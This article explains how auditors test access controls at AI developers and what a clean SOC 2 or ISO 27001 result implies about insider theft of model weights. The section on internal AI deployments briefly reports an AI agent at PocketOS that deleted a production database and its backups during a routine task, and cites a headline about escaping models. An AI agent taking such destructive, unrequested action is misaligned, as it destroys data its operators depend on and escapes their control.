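# Compliance audits of access controls at AI companies and what they show about insider risk

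## Insiders, access controls and audits at AI companies

A compliance audit is an independent check of whether an organisation meets stated criteria, such as a standard, a law or its own policy. Companies that develop large AI models hire auditors to check their security. Much of this work concerns access controls, which are the rules and mechanisms that determine who may reach a system, file or room and what they may do there. The companies cite the results to customers, governments and the public as evidence that their systems are secure. But employees and contractors with authorised access are also a danger, because they may steal or leak what the company has built.

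### What an AI developer has to protect

A developer's most sensitive asset is usually the file of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that the weights are the product of the enormous computing power, data and skill needed to train a leading model. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief who copies the file avoids. To run the model, the thief needs computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. The stolen copy also runs outside the developer's monitoring and safeguards.

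The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so moving them takes time and is easier to notice. Much of a developer's other confidential information is far smaller, and an engineer can memorize a model's architecture. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the analysis to training techniques and design know-how, which are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and employees' memories. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of them. Developers also hold customer data, business plans and unreleased models.

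Many people need some of this access for their work. Researchers run experiments on trained models, engineers put the models into service, and administrators, who often have very broad powers, maintain machines and accounts. Contractors may do any of these jobs, and a cloud company's staff may run the data centre where the weights are stored. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access to weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Stray copies also make it harder to count who has access. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

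AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have added another route into company systems. They may act under an employee's account or have their own. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. An agent with too much access can cause unintended damage. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent at PocketOS, a software company, encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. The chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation.

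### Insider risk and its forms

An insider is a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, including contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. Insider risk is the chance that such a person causes harm by theft, leakage or sabotage, on purpose or by mistake. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes anyone who once had authorised access and anyone with inside knowledge of the organisation. The wider definition matters for people who have left, because they still remember what they learned and sometimes have a working account that nobody closed.

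The plainest case is deliberate theft, in which an employee copies weights or source code to sell them, take them to a new employer or found a company. Leaking to a rival or the press can take much less, perhaps a forwarded message or a photograph of a screen, and the person responsible may believe that the public ought to know. Insiders can also sabotage a system without taking anything. In September 2026, CISA published the first revision of its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* since 2020, in which it warns that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

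CISA divides carelessness into negligence, where someone knows the policy and ignores it, and accident, such as sending a sensitive document to a mistyped address. The 2026 guide also covers unapproved AI tools, a newer way to lose information. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that CISA's own acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT, under a temporary exception from the agency's parent department.

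States and criminal groups can also work through an insider. RAND's list of ways to reach model weights includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", in which the attacker gets its own person hired. CISA calls it a collusive threat when an insider works with an outside party. Security experts often disagree about which attacks are feasible, but those RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

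A defence against one form of insider threat may do nothing against another. An on-screen warning can stop a careless employee but does little to stop a thief. Requiring a second person to approve each copy hampers a thief who works alone but does little against two who collude. Access control is also only part of what CISA recommends. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* lists five characteristics of an effective programme from the guide, one of which is controlling and tracking access. Others are assessing the risk that individual insiders pose and working with people who may be moving towards harmful behaviour. An audit of access controls need not examine either of these.

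Press accounts of the guide's material on AI differ. Infosecurity Magazine says it covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive but doesn't assess AI's broader role in insider incidents. That description seems inconsistent with the guide's passage on poisoned training data. SecureWorld says the guide leaves out AI agents and machine accounts. Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-management company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that both now count as insiders. A narrower definition counts only people as insiders and treats an agent as extending a person's reach. Because a person can misuse a service account but can't bribe it, this definition has the advantage of keeping attention on motive.

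### The main access controls, followed through one request

Suppose a researcher wants to copy the weights of an unreleased model to another machine for an experiment. The researcher first logs in with a password and, at a careful company, a physical security key. This makes it likely that the person at the keyboard is the account's owner, but it doesn't show what the owner intends to do.

The system then looks up the researcher's role. Companies typically grant permissions to roles, such as "training engineer" or "payroll administrator", and assign people to those roles. Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the access its task needs. If the experiment only requires sending the model questions and recording the answers, the company can give the researcher an interface that does this but doesn't allow copying the file. RAND found that most uses of weights do not require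 full read access, which makes such interfaces one of the more promising protections against a dishonest employee.

If the experiment does need a copy, the next control is two-party authorisation, a rule that a second person must approve a sensitive action. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes a design in which nobody has persistent access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access asks a coworker for it for a limited time and gives a business reason. In a May 2025 report on its "ASL-3" safeguards, a tier of protections for its more capable models, Anthropic described an automated version for model weights. An employee authenticates with a security key, writes a justification and gets a second party's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. This makes a single stolen account much less useful. How well it protects against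 an insider depends on how well the approver judges a colleague's stated reason, perhaps many times a week.

Logs of requests, approvals and copies help investigators after a theft, and they can help prevent one if a person or an automatic alarm checks them in time. Anthropic was also introducing limits on the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold weights. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabits a second, a two-terabyte file would take more than 18 days to leave, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its controls of this kind preliminary.

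Two further controls, periodic access reviews and departure procedures, operate less often. In an access review, a manager checks a list of accounts, every quarter for instance, to confirm that each person still needs the access listed. The review should catch a researcher who changed teams in the spring and can still request weights in the summer, but the old access remains open until the review takes place. When somebody leaves, the company closes their accounts and recovers its equipment. Security Today reports that, for involuntary departures, CISA advises personnel managers to coordinate with the technology and security staff, remove physical and remote access according to risk, and prevent unescorted visits afterwards.

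A researcher with a real project can pass every one of these checks honestly and decide to steal the copy a week later. The login was valid, the role was right, the colleague had good reason to approve, and the log records an authorised action. In 2025, Anthropic committed to guarding against "basic" insiders, meaning those without access to systems that process weights. It classed insiders like this researcher, who had such access or could request it for a limited time, as "sophisticated" and did not require its ASL-3 standard to stop them.

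### Kinds of independent check

People use "audit" loosely for several activities that produce different evidence. In the general sense, an audit compares practice with stated criteria. In an attestation, a professional signs an opinion on what a company's managers assert. A common example is the SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls, either at one date (Type 1) or over a period (Type 2). In certification, the company receives a certificate stating that it conforms to a standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. In a penetration test, specialists attack the company's systems with its permission. An investigation starts from a suspicion or a known loss.

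| Check | What the checker does | Who usually pays | Who usually reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit in the general sense | Compares practice with a standard, law or policy | The company; sometimes a customer or regulator | Managers, the board and whoever required the audit |
| Attestation | Examines evidence and signs an opinion | The company | Customers, often under a confidentiality agreement |
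| Certification | Assesses the company against a standard and issues a certificate | The company | Anyone may see the certificate; the company keeps the detailed findings |
| Penetration test | Tries to break in, within agreed limits | The company | The security team; customers may get a summary |
| Investigation | Reconstructs what particular people did | The company, or the state in a criminal case | Managers and lawyers; a court if the case gets that far |

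An auditor and a penetration tester can reach opposite conclusions about the same control, such as a rule that requests for model weights need a second person's approval. The auditor examines a set of requests, finds a second approval on each, and concludes that the control worked. The tester requests the weights for a plausible but invented experiment, gets a busy colleague to approve it, and concludes that the control failed. Both may be right, because people can follow the rule and still approve a false request.

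For most of these checks, the company being examined chooses and pays the examiner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside verification of AI developers' safety and security claims, calls for disclosure of financial relationships, terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Under the proposal, boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, while outsiders would often see only a summary or a redacted version. This concession is reasonable because a detailed list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but it leaves the public dependent on someone else's choice of what to include.

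### The RAND security levels

Audit criteria describe what a company should do, while the scale introduced in RAND's 2024 report starts from the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including two specialists in insider threats, and compiled 38 ways of stealing model weights. The report sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class that each should stop. It also lists the minimum measures a system needs at each level.

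An SL1 system should stop amateurs, and an SL2 system should stop most professional attackers who act opportunistically and with moderate effort. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2 but calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, whom RAND groups with criminal syndicates because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 and SL5 include SL3's defences against insiders. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests of employees, and SL5 adds supervision of everyone who physically enters the secured area.

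Many of the controls in the researcher's story are low on this scale. SL1 already includes least privilege, multifactor login and an access log. SL3 adds approval by more than one person, restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider threat programme and attack exercises that include insiders. A company could therefore satisfy an auditor on every login, role and log and still be at a level that RAND did not intend to stop an employee. However, RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed over the details of SL3, the level that begins to address insiders.

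A clean audit result means the auditor found no serious failure to meet the criteria within the systems, sites, people and period the audit covered. What can an outsider conclude from that about the chance that an insider will steal the company's model weights?

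## How an auditor tests access controls

Technology companies commonly show customers the result of an audit, either a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. To interpret either one, a reader needs to know which systems the auditor examined and how the auditor treated any failures.

### From description to opinion in a SOC 2 examination

A SOC 2 examination starts with the company's managers describing the system they want examined, including its infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures, and listing the controls that protect it. They also sign an assertion that the description is accurate, that the controls are well designed and, in a Type 2 examination, that the controls worked throughout the period examined. QuesTek, which sells materials-science software, followed this pattern in its report for March 2025 to February 2026, *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC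 2® Type 2)* (2026). The managers' assertion and the opinion of the audit firm, Insight Assurance, are both dated 11 June 2026.

The company being audited decides much of the scope. It chooses among five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. QuesTek chose only security, as did METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI models could cause catastrophes by acting autonomously and that handles confidential information about unreleased models. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which it runs evaluations but excludes developer sandboxes and non-production accounts. Both companies' reports also exclude the cloud companies that host their systems, so the auditor's conclusions hold only if those companies' controls work too. To address this, METR reviews its host's SOC 2 report every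 year. An AI developer could likewise submit its customer-facing service for examination and leave out the research cluster where staff train and copy unreleased models.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria but does not prescribe the controls that meet them, so each company can tailor its own, as the audit firm Linford & Company explains in *SOC 2 Type 2 Reports*. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) acknowledges that applying the criteria takes judgement, so the institute adds "points of focus" to each one. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) describes these as considerations that could apply to a company, not as criteria in themselves. This difference can matter for insider risk. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the points of focus revised in 2022 address immediately restricting access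 for remote employees who leave. METR allows itself three days to do this, and its auditor still found the design of its controls suitable.

METR had a Type 1 examination, so the auditor judged only the design of the controls as of 1 August 2025. A Type 2 examination covers a period of at least three months, and typically six to twelve, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. The Type 2 report lists each control with the auditor's test and its result. If a control failed, the auditor records an exception. Managers can reply in a separate section, but nobody audits the reply. QuesTek's auditor, for example, expressly gave no opinion on the company's responses.

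The auditor then gives one of four opinions. An unqualified opinion means that the description is fair and the controls met the criteria "in all material respects". An auditor can give one despite noting exceptions, as QuesTek's auditor did. A qualified opinion reaches the same conclusion except for a stated problem, such as a repeated failure to close former employees' accounts. An adverse opinion means that the failures were so serious and widespread that the controls as a whole did not meet the criteria. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence to decide issues a disclaimer of opinion. The AICPA's guide for auditors includes a model report for a disclaimer caused by a limit on the auditor's scope.

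Even an unqualified opinion gives only reasonable assurance. QuesTek's and METR's auditors both warn that people make mistakes and circumvent controls, and that controls can become inadequate when conditions change. METR's managers add in their description that controls can be no more effective than the integrity of the people who create, run and monitor them. METR's auditor signed its report in December 2025. In March 2026, outside attackers stole a key for running public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. METR (2026) classed the incident as a near-miss.

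### What the access criteria cover

The AICPA's CC6 criteria cover logical and physical access. Their main text dates from 2017, and the AICPA still offered the version with the 2022 points of focus in November 2026, when Open Security Architecture downloaded it for *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, a comparison with US government controls. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001:2022 has a comparable list of 93 controls. The table pairs the entries most relevant to insiders.

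| Subject | AICPA criterion | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 control |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of information | CC6.1: the company uses access software, infrastructure and architecture to protect its information assets | 5.15, access control: the company sets rules for physical and logical access |
| Accounts | CC6.2: the company registers and authorises users before issuing credentials, and removes the credentials when authorisation ends | 5.18, access rights: the company grants, reviews, changes and removes rights under its own access policy |
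| Roles and powers | CC6.3: the company grants, changes and removes access according to roles and system design, considering least privilege and segregation of duties | 8.2, privileged access rights: the company restricts and manages who gets special powers and how they use them |
| Movement of data | CC6.7: the company restricts the transmission, movement and removal of information to authorised users and processes | 8.12, data leakage prevention: the company applies protective measures to systems, networks and devices that handle sensitive information |
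| Monitoring | CC7.2: the company watches its systems for anomalies that may indicate malicious acts, disasters or errors, and analyses them | 8.15, logging: the company produces, stores, protects and analyses logs |
| Screening | METR lists background checks under CC1.1 and CC1.4, which concern integrity and competence | 6.1, screening: the company checks candidates before they join and continues to check staff, in proportion to the risk |

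These are aims, and a company has considerable freedom in how it meets them. Under CC6.3 it must give "consideration" to least privilege and to segregation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person controls all of it. The company and its auditor judge how narrow each person's access should be.

CC6.7 seems most relevant to the theft of model weights, but its wording allows authorised users to move information. The controls METR lists under it are encryption of portable devices, central management of mobile devices and encryption of data sent over public networks. Encryption protects data on a lost laptop or an intercepted connection, but it does little against an employee who can open the file. Device management might block some uploads, although METR describes it only as a way to manage the devices that support its service.

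The monitoring controls also lean toward outside threats. The controls METR lists under CC7.2 include intrusion detection, a log management tool and alerts at preset thresholds. Its stated security commitment is to use intrusion detection against attacks by users outside the system's boundaries. An auditor can properly find such a design suitable, because auditors judge controls against the company's own commitments as well as the AICPA's criteria. Readers concerned about insider risk therefore need to see the individual controls, which appear in the full report but not on a company's security web page.

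### Four ways of getting evidence

Auditors get evidence by inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance, listed here from weakest to strongest, as in the US standard for auditing public companies' financial controls. To test a rule that a second person must approve each copy of a model's weights, an auditor could ask staff whether they follow it, watch an approval, inspect approval records, or independently repeat the approver's checks.

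Inquiry means asking the people who run the control how it works. It is quick and often reveals confusion about the rule, but an employee may describe the policy instead of what people actually do. Under auditing standards, inquiry alone is not sufficient evidence that a control operated. Observation means watching an employee submit a request and a colleague approve it. This shows only that the process worked once, and employees may have followed it more carefully because the auditor was watching.

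Inspection means examining records, such as approval tickets, system settings and logs. The auditor can cover a whole year this way, but the evidence is only as reliable as the records. If an administrator can copy weights without creating a ticket, inspecting approved tickets will not reveal it. In reperformance, the auditor carries out the control independently and compares the outcome. For example, the auditor might submit a request without an approver and see whether the system refuses it.

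The ranking fits automatic controls better than controls that depend on judgement. A refused request is strong evidence of how a program works, because the program should behave the same way until somebody changes it. An auditor can't as easily repeat a researcher's decision that a colleague's experiment needed the weights, because the auditor rarely knows enough about the research.

### Testing the removal of leavers' access

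Suppose an AI developer has the same rule as METR, that staff must close a leaver's access within three days, and the audit covers a calendar year. The auditor first asks the personnel department for a list of everyone who left during the year. The list has 84 names.

Next the auditor checks that the list is complete. A sample from an incomplete list can show no errors because the missing people are the ones whose accounts nobody closed. The auditor compares the names with payroll records and staffing agency invoices and finds 21 contractors who also left but whom the personnel department does not track, which brings the list to 105. The wording of a policy can easily create this gap. METR's written control, for instance, refers to "terminated employees". The auditor can also search all active accounts for any that do not belong to a current worker.

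The auditor then selects 25 of the 105 leavers at random, a number that limits how rare a failure the test is likely to catch. For each person, the auditor takes the last working day from personnel or agency records and the time of closure from the systems themselves. A ticket marked "done" is weaker evidence, since somebody can close the ticket and forget the account. Four of the 25 might look like this:

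| Leaver | Last day | Company login closed | Key to weight storage cancelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 3 March | 3 March | 3 March | Within the rule |
| Recruiter | 16 May | 18 May | Had no key | Within the rule |
| Contractor | 30 June | 9 July | Had no key | Exception: access lasted nine days |
| Researcher | 12 August | 12 August | 30 September | Exception: key lasted 49 days |

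The researcher's case is more dangerous, and an auditor who checked only the company login would have passed it. Engineers often hold keys, tokens and local accounts that the central login does not control, so the test has to cover every system in scope that someone who has left could still access.

If the other 21 leavers lost their access in time, the auditor records that 2 of 25 kept it beyond the limit and asks why. If the contractor's manager forgot to report the departure, the same thing could happen with any contractor, so the auditor may select more of them. Logs can show whether anyone used the researcher's key after 12 August. Even if no one did, the key is still an exception because the control failed.

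The auditor judges whether the two exceptions affect the opinion by considering how serious they are, how many other leavers they might represent and whether another control limited the damage. In this example, the company found the researcher's key in a quarterly access review on 30 September. That counts in the company's favour, but the key had still worked for seven weeks.

The recruiter could still log in for two days after leaving, but the company passed the test because the auditor checks whether it followed its own rule, which allowed the delay. The test also begins on the last working day, so the company would pass even if a researcher had copied files during a notice period, as long as it closed the researcher's accounts on time.

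### Testing access reviews and privileged roles

The same developer reviews access every quarter, so the auditor should find four reviews for the year. The auditor inspects the dates and signatures, then checks that each manager worked from a complete list of accounts taken from the system at the time. The auditor also picks ten accounts that managers marked for removal and checks the system log to see when each account's access ended. METR's version of this control also requires staff to track the necessary changes to completion, so that the problems found in a review are fixed.

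A signature shows that a manager finished the review, but not how carefully they did it. To test this, the auditor can take 20 accounts that managers decided to keep and compare each account's access with its owner's current job. An engineer who moved to the sales team in April and still had training-cluster access after the June review would be an exception. The auditor can also check how long the review took. If a manager approved 400 accounts in two minutes, the company followed its procedure but probably got little protection from it. Secure Controls Framework's *What does SOC 2 CC6 require?* lists irregular access reviews, shared credentials and former employees who keep access among the common findings in this area.

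For a privileged role, such as administrator of the storage that holds model weights, the auditor gets a list of everyone who has the role from the system and compares it with the list of people whom managers authorised. The system's list may omit people who have the role indirectly, through group membership or the power to change permissions. A list from one day also omits anyone who held the role for a week and gave it up before then, so the auditor needs the log of every grant during the audit period, with the approval and reason for each.

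If a role is supposed to expire automatically after eight hours, the auditor can inspect the setting and follow one grant of access until it ends. One example is often enough for an automatic control, provided the auditor also checks who could have changed the setting during the year. Someone who can turn expiry off, copy a file and turn it back on has more access than the role's description suggests.

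### How an ISO/IEC 27001 audit differs

An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor would look at many of the same records, but the certificate covers a management system, which is how a company identifies its security risks, chooses controls, checks its own performance and corrects problems. The standard's main clauses set requirements for that system. The company compares its chosen controls with the list in Annex A to check that it has not overlooked a necessary one.

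The company records those choices in a statement of applicability, where it gives its reasons for including or excluding each control and says whether it has implemented the ones it included. A company could exclude data leakage prevention if it could justify the decision from its risk assessment, but the auditor can challenge a weak justification. The certificate gives only the name and broad scope of the certified operation, so a reader would have to ask for the statement of applicability to learn which controls the company included.

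Certification normally has two stages. The auditor first reviews the company's documents and readiness, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with surveillance visits at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. A surveillance visit covers only part of the system, so an auditor may look closely at departing employees' access one year and at other matters the next.

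A SOC 2 auditor would list the two late closures in the leaver test as exceptions in a report that customers can read. An ISO auditor might record a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, and ask the company to find the cause and correct it. The ISO auditor would also want to know whether the company's internal audit had already noticed the problem. If the nonconformity is minor and the company has an acceptable plan to correct it, the company can still be certified, and the public certificate will not mention the nonconformity. The ISO approach is good for making a company fix problems, but it gives outsiders less to examine than a SOC 2 report does.

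### Tests written for AI developers

The general criteria do not mention model weights. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, added some of the missing detail in *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which sets out controls for companies that train AI models and steps for auditing each one. The first useful step is to confirm that independent assessments include training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure, which would reveal whether an earlier audit covered only the customer-facing product.

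When employees leave, the auditor checks their access to development environments, training datasets, research repositories and model registries, where companies catalogue versions of their models. The guidelines also cover service accounts, delays in removing access, and changes of role. They are less clear about how quickly the company must act. One control requires it to change or remove access in a "timely manner", but the steps for employment termination call for immediate revocation. METR's three-day limit might pass under the first wording and fail under the second.

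Privileged access should be time-limited, and auditors look for short-lived credentials for critical operations on models. They also check that no one person can access both raw training data and production models. This rule could be hard for a small developer to follow, because one engineer may prepare the data and later put the model into service. Auditors also sample hiring records to see whether the company finished background checks before it granted privileged access.

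The guidelines address theft most specifically where they cover logs and data leaving the company. Auditors verify that logs record access to model weights, that defined events such as unauthorised copying trigger alerts, and that staff review anomalies and act on them. They also check that data loss prevention software, which detects or blocks sensitive files leaving the company, has rules protecting model files, and that the company periodically tests whether those rules work. Auditors also examine exceptions for legitimate large exports, which matter because an employee who plans to take a model may try to disguise the transfer as one.

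In many of the steps, however, the auditor only checks that a policy exists or contains a certain provision. The steps for people who have left the company do not set a sample size or explain how to check that the list of leavers is complete. The Cloud Security Alliance does describe a completeness check in its guidelines on software development, where auditors compare the company's inventory of models with its training logs and deployment records before choosing a sample. An experienced auditor would apply the same method to the list of leavers. The quality of the testing depends heavily on the auditor's experience, and the alliance advises auditors to use professional judgement.

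The guidelines also appear to contain an error about AI agents. The control restricts agents to the tools they need for a task, but the audit steps listed under it cover users' identities and consent in training data. An auditor could complete all of these steps without finding out what any agent can do.

HITRUST, a US organisation with its own security certification, has a narrower requirement that limits who can view or change deployed AI models, according to least privilege. Its assessors examine the policy, the procedure and the implementation separately, and test samples where possible. Because the requirement refers to deployed models, an unreleased model still in training appears to fall outside it.

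### Findings that an access audit can state

A properly worded finding names the control, the period or date, and what the auditor examined. The examples below use the hypothetical developer with the three-day rule.

| Control | Evidence | Finding that the auditor can state |
|---|---|---|
| Leaver procedure, design only | Inspection of the written procedure | On 1 August, the company had a procedure to close leavers' access within three days |
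| Leaver procedure, in operation | Personnel, agency and system records for 25 leavers | Two of the 25 leavers selected from 105 kept access beyond the three-day limit |
| Quarterly access review | Four completed reviews and ten access rights marked for removal | Managers completed all four reviews, and staff removed the ten access rights selected |
| Privileged role | Log of all grants during the year, compared with approvals | Everyone who held the weight-storage administrator role had a recorded approval |
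| Two-party authorisation | Settings, their change history and one request without an approver | The system refused the request, and nobody changed the relevant settings during the year |
| Background screening | Hiring records for 15 people with privileged access | The company finished the checks on all 15 before granting that access |
| Logging of access to weights | Test reads of a weight file and a sample of alerts | The log recorded the test reads, and staff reviewed each sampled alert within one day |

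## What a clean audit result implies

Suppose the auditor in the leaver example had found no late closures among the 25 people selected. Some of the other 80 might still have kept their access too long. The auditor can use statistics to estimate an upper limit on how many, but that limit is higher than a reader of a clean report might expect.

### What a clean sample rules out

If a share p of all items are exceptions, and the auditor picks n items at random from a large population, the chance of picking no exceptions is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the exception rate:

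p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 items the bound is about 11.3%. If one item in nine were an exception, about one in twenty samples of 25 would contain none. The size of the population hardly matters unless it is small. With only 105 leavers the bound is a little lower, but 25 clean results would still be consistent with ten late closures among the other 80.

| Items tested, with no exceptions | 95% upper bound on the exception rate | Chance of including one particular account out of 2,000 |
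|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 1.25% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 15% |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Under its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor who finds no exceptions in 60 items may accept that the true exception rate is probably below 5%. An auditor who finds two or more may have to conclude the opposite. The 5% is a "tolerable rate", the highest exception rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less where the auditor relies mainly on the sample, and 10% or more where other tests support the same conclusion. A control that failed 10% of the time would produce a clean sample of 25 items about 7% of the time.

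Tolerable rates make sense for a company's financial accounts. As the PCAOB points out, a payment with no recorded approval may still be proper, so wrong entries should be rarer than missed approvals. Small mistakes may also leave the totals roughly right. Tolerable rates are less suitable for access to model weights, because a thief needs only one account. If one account in 2,000 can read the weights when it shouldn't, the exception rate is 0.05%, far below any tolerable rate. A random sample of 25 accounts would include that one 1.25% of the time. For a 95% chance of including it, the auditor would have to test 1,900 accounts.

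Random sampling works well for detecting the lapses of a manager who often forgets to report departures, because they happen throughout the year and appear in samples roughly as often as they occur. But someone who wants secret access will create as few exceptions as possible. They may also remove the extra permission before the auditor asks for the list of accounts, or keep the account off the list. As with the incomplete list of leavers, sampling won't reveal an account missing from the list. The PCAOB adds that sampling generally doesn't suit controls that depend mainly on dividing duties between people.

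An access auditor could check all twelve administrators of the weight storage and sample everyone else. The PCAOB takes a similar approach to tests of account balances, telling auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling. Checking every administrator helps if the dangerous account belongs to a known administrator, but not if an ordinary account has acquired an administrator's powers.

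Software can compare all 2,000 accounts with the list of authorised people, and repeat the comparison every day to catch a permission that lasted only a week. This removes the sampling limit if the account data are complete, the authorised list is correct and the rule is precise enough for a program to apply. A program can check that "every account that can read weights has a current approval", but not that "everyone's access fits their work", because somebody has to judge what the work requires. A program will also pass an account that a manager approved on a false pretext. Similarly, the PCAOB notes that a financial auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement by using the wrong procedure or failing to recognise the problem.

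### When a clean result should lower the estimated risk

Even a test of every account only measures whether the company followed a rule. To get from there to the chance of a theft, a reader can use Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability after new evidence. Let T be an insider theft in the coming year and C a clean audit result:

odds of T after C = odds of T before C × P(C if T) / P(C if no T)

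A clean audit result lowers the estimated risk of theft only if companies about to suffer a theft get clean results less often than other companies do. If both groups get them equally often, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and a clean result leaves the estimate unchanged, however carefully the auditor worked.

A clean audit result is evidence against some methods of insider theft but not others. A thief who uses a former employee's account that was never closed relies on a control failure, which a good audit has some chance of finding. A researcher who steals model weights through a properly approved request doesn't need any control to fail. The company would have passed the audit whether or not this researcher planned to steal, so the result is no evidence against this kind of theft.

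The numbers in the following example are all assumptions. A company's risk of insider theft is 5% a year. Control failures account for 40% of this risk, or 2 percentage points, and properly granted access accounts for the other 3. Companies about to suffer a theft through a control failure get clean results half as often as other companies do. A clean result then cuts the 2 points to about 1 and leaves the 3 points alone, so the estimated risk falls from 5% to about 4%. (The exact answer is 4.04%, because making one possibility less likely makes all the others slightly more likely.)

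The next table varies the assumptions but keeps the initial risk at 5%.

| Assumed share of risk from control failures | Risk if the audit passes every company | Risk if a clean result halves that share | Risk if a clean result removes that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.75% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| 80% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

A clean result on a demanding audit can lower the estimate of insider risk a great deal if most insider thefts use forgotten accounts and excessive permissions, but even a perfect audit can't lower it much if most thefts use access that the thief properly holds.

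An audit that passes every company provides no information, and accountants have begun to worry about weak SOC 2 work. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy reported that a flood of low-quality reports could erode confidence in the service. The journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance that the accountants' institute gave in May to the people who review audit firms' work. Corporate Compliance Insights covered allegations that the compliance company Delve had supplied fabricated board minutes and prefilled risk assessments. Delve has denied them, and they remain unproven. If a supplier did prepare evidence that way, careful and careless companies would give their auditors much the same documents.

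When most companies pass, a failure is more informative than a pass. Suppose a company has a 45% chance of passing if it will later suffer a theft through a control failure, and a 90% chance otherwise. With the other assumptions unchanged, a failed audit raises the estimated risk from 5% to about 13%, while a pass lowers it only to about 4%. Readers of a SOC 2 report therefore have good reason to look for the exceptions before relying on the opinion at the front.

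### Gaps between the audited controls and the risk

The example assumed that the audit covered every control whose failure could allow a theft, but most audits cover less. Brundage and colleagues describe a "boundary mismatch", in which a company protects its public product well but leaves its training systems, weight storage or code repositories more exposed. An auditor may also examine the best-known model and miss others. Developers keep intermediate versions, research models and variants for particular customers, and sometimes transfer custom weights to a data centre that a customer controls. Each copy may have its own list of people with access, and a thief can choose the least protected one.

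Managers also influence what the auditor looks for within the scope. Besides choosing the criteria, METR was responsible for identifying the risks to its own commitments, according to its auditor. If a developer's managers overlook the risk that an approved researcher might steal weights, they may have no control against it for the auditor to test. Managers may leave such gaps without trying to hide anything. METR wrote its system description for the common needs of many readers, its auditor explains, so the description may omit something that matters to a particular reader. A developer's customers usually want to know whether their own data is safe, so managers who write for them may say little about the weights.

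A clean result also becomes weaker evidence over time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and software. Access lists change whenever somebody joins a project. Employees' intentions can change even when every setting stays the same, for example if a competitor offers someone a job a month after the audit.

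Two people who collude to get past two-party authorisation also leave records that look correct, with a request, a reason and a genuine second approval. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, a standard on fraud, warns that people working together can present false evidence that controls have been operating effectively.

Some information is so brief that an insider can take it away just by remembering it. METR's most sensitive category of data includes the performance, identity or even the existence of unreleased models, and an employee could reveal in one sentence that such a model exists. METR has used code names, separation between teams and short retention periods to limit how many people learn such things. An auditor can test those measures and check who opened a document, but cannot test what the reader will remember or repeat after leaving.

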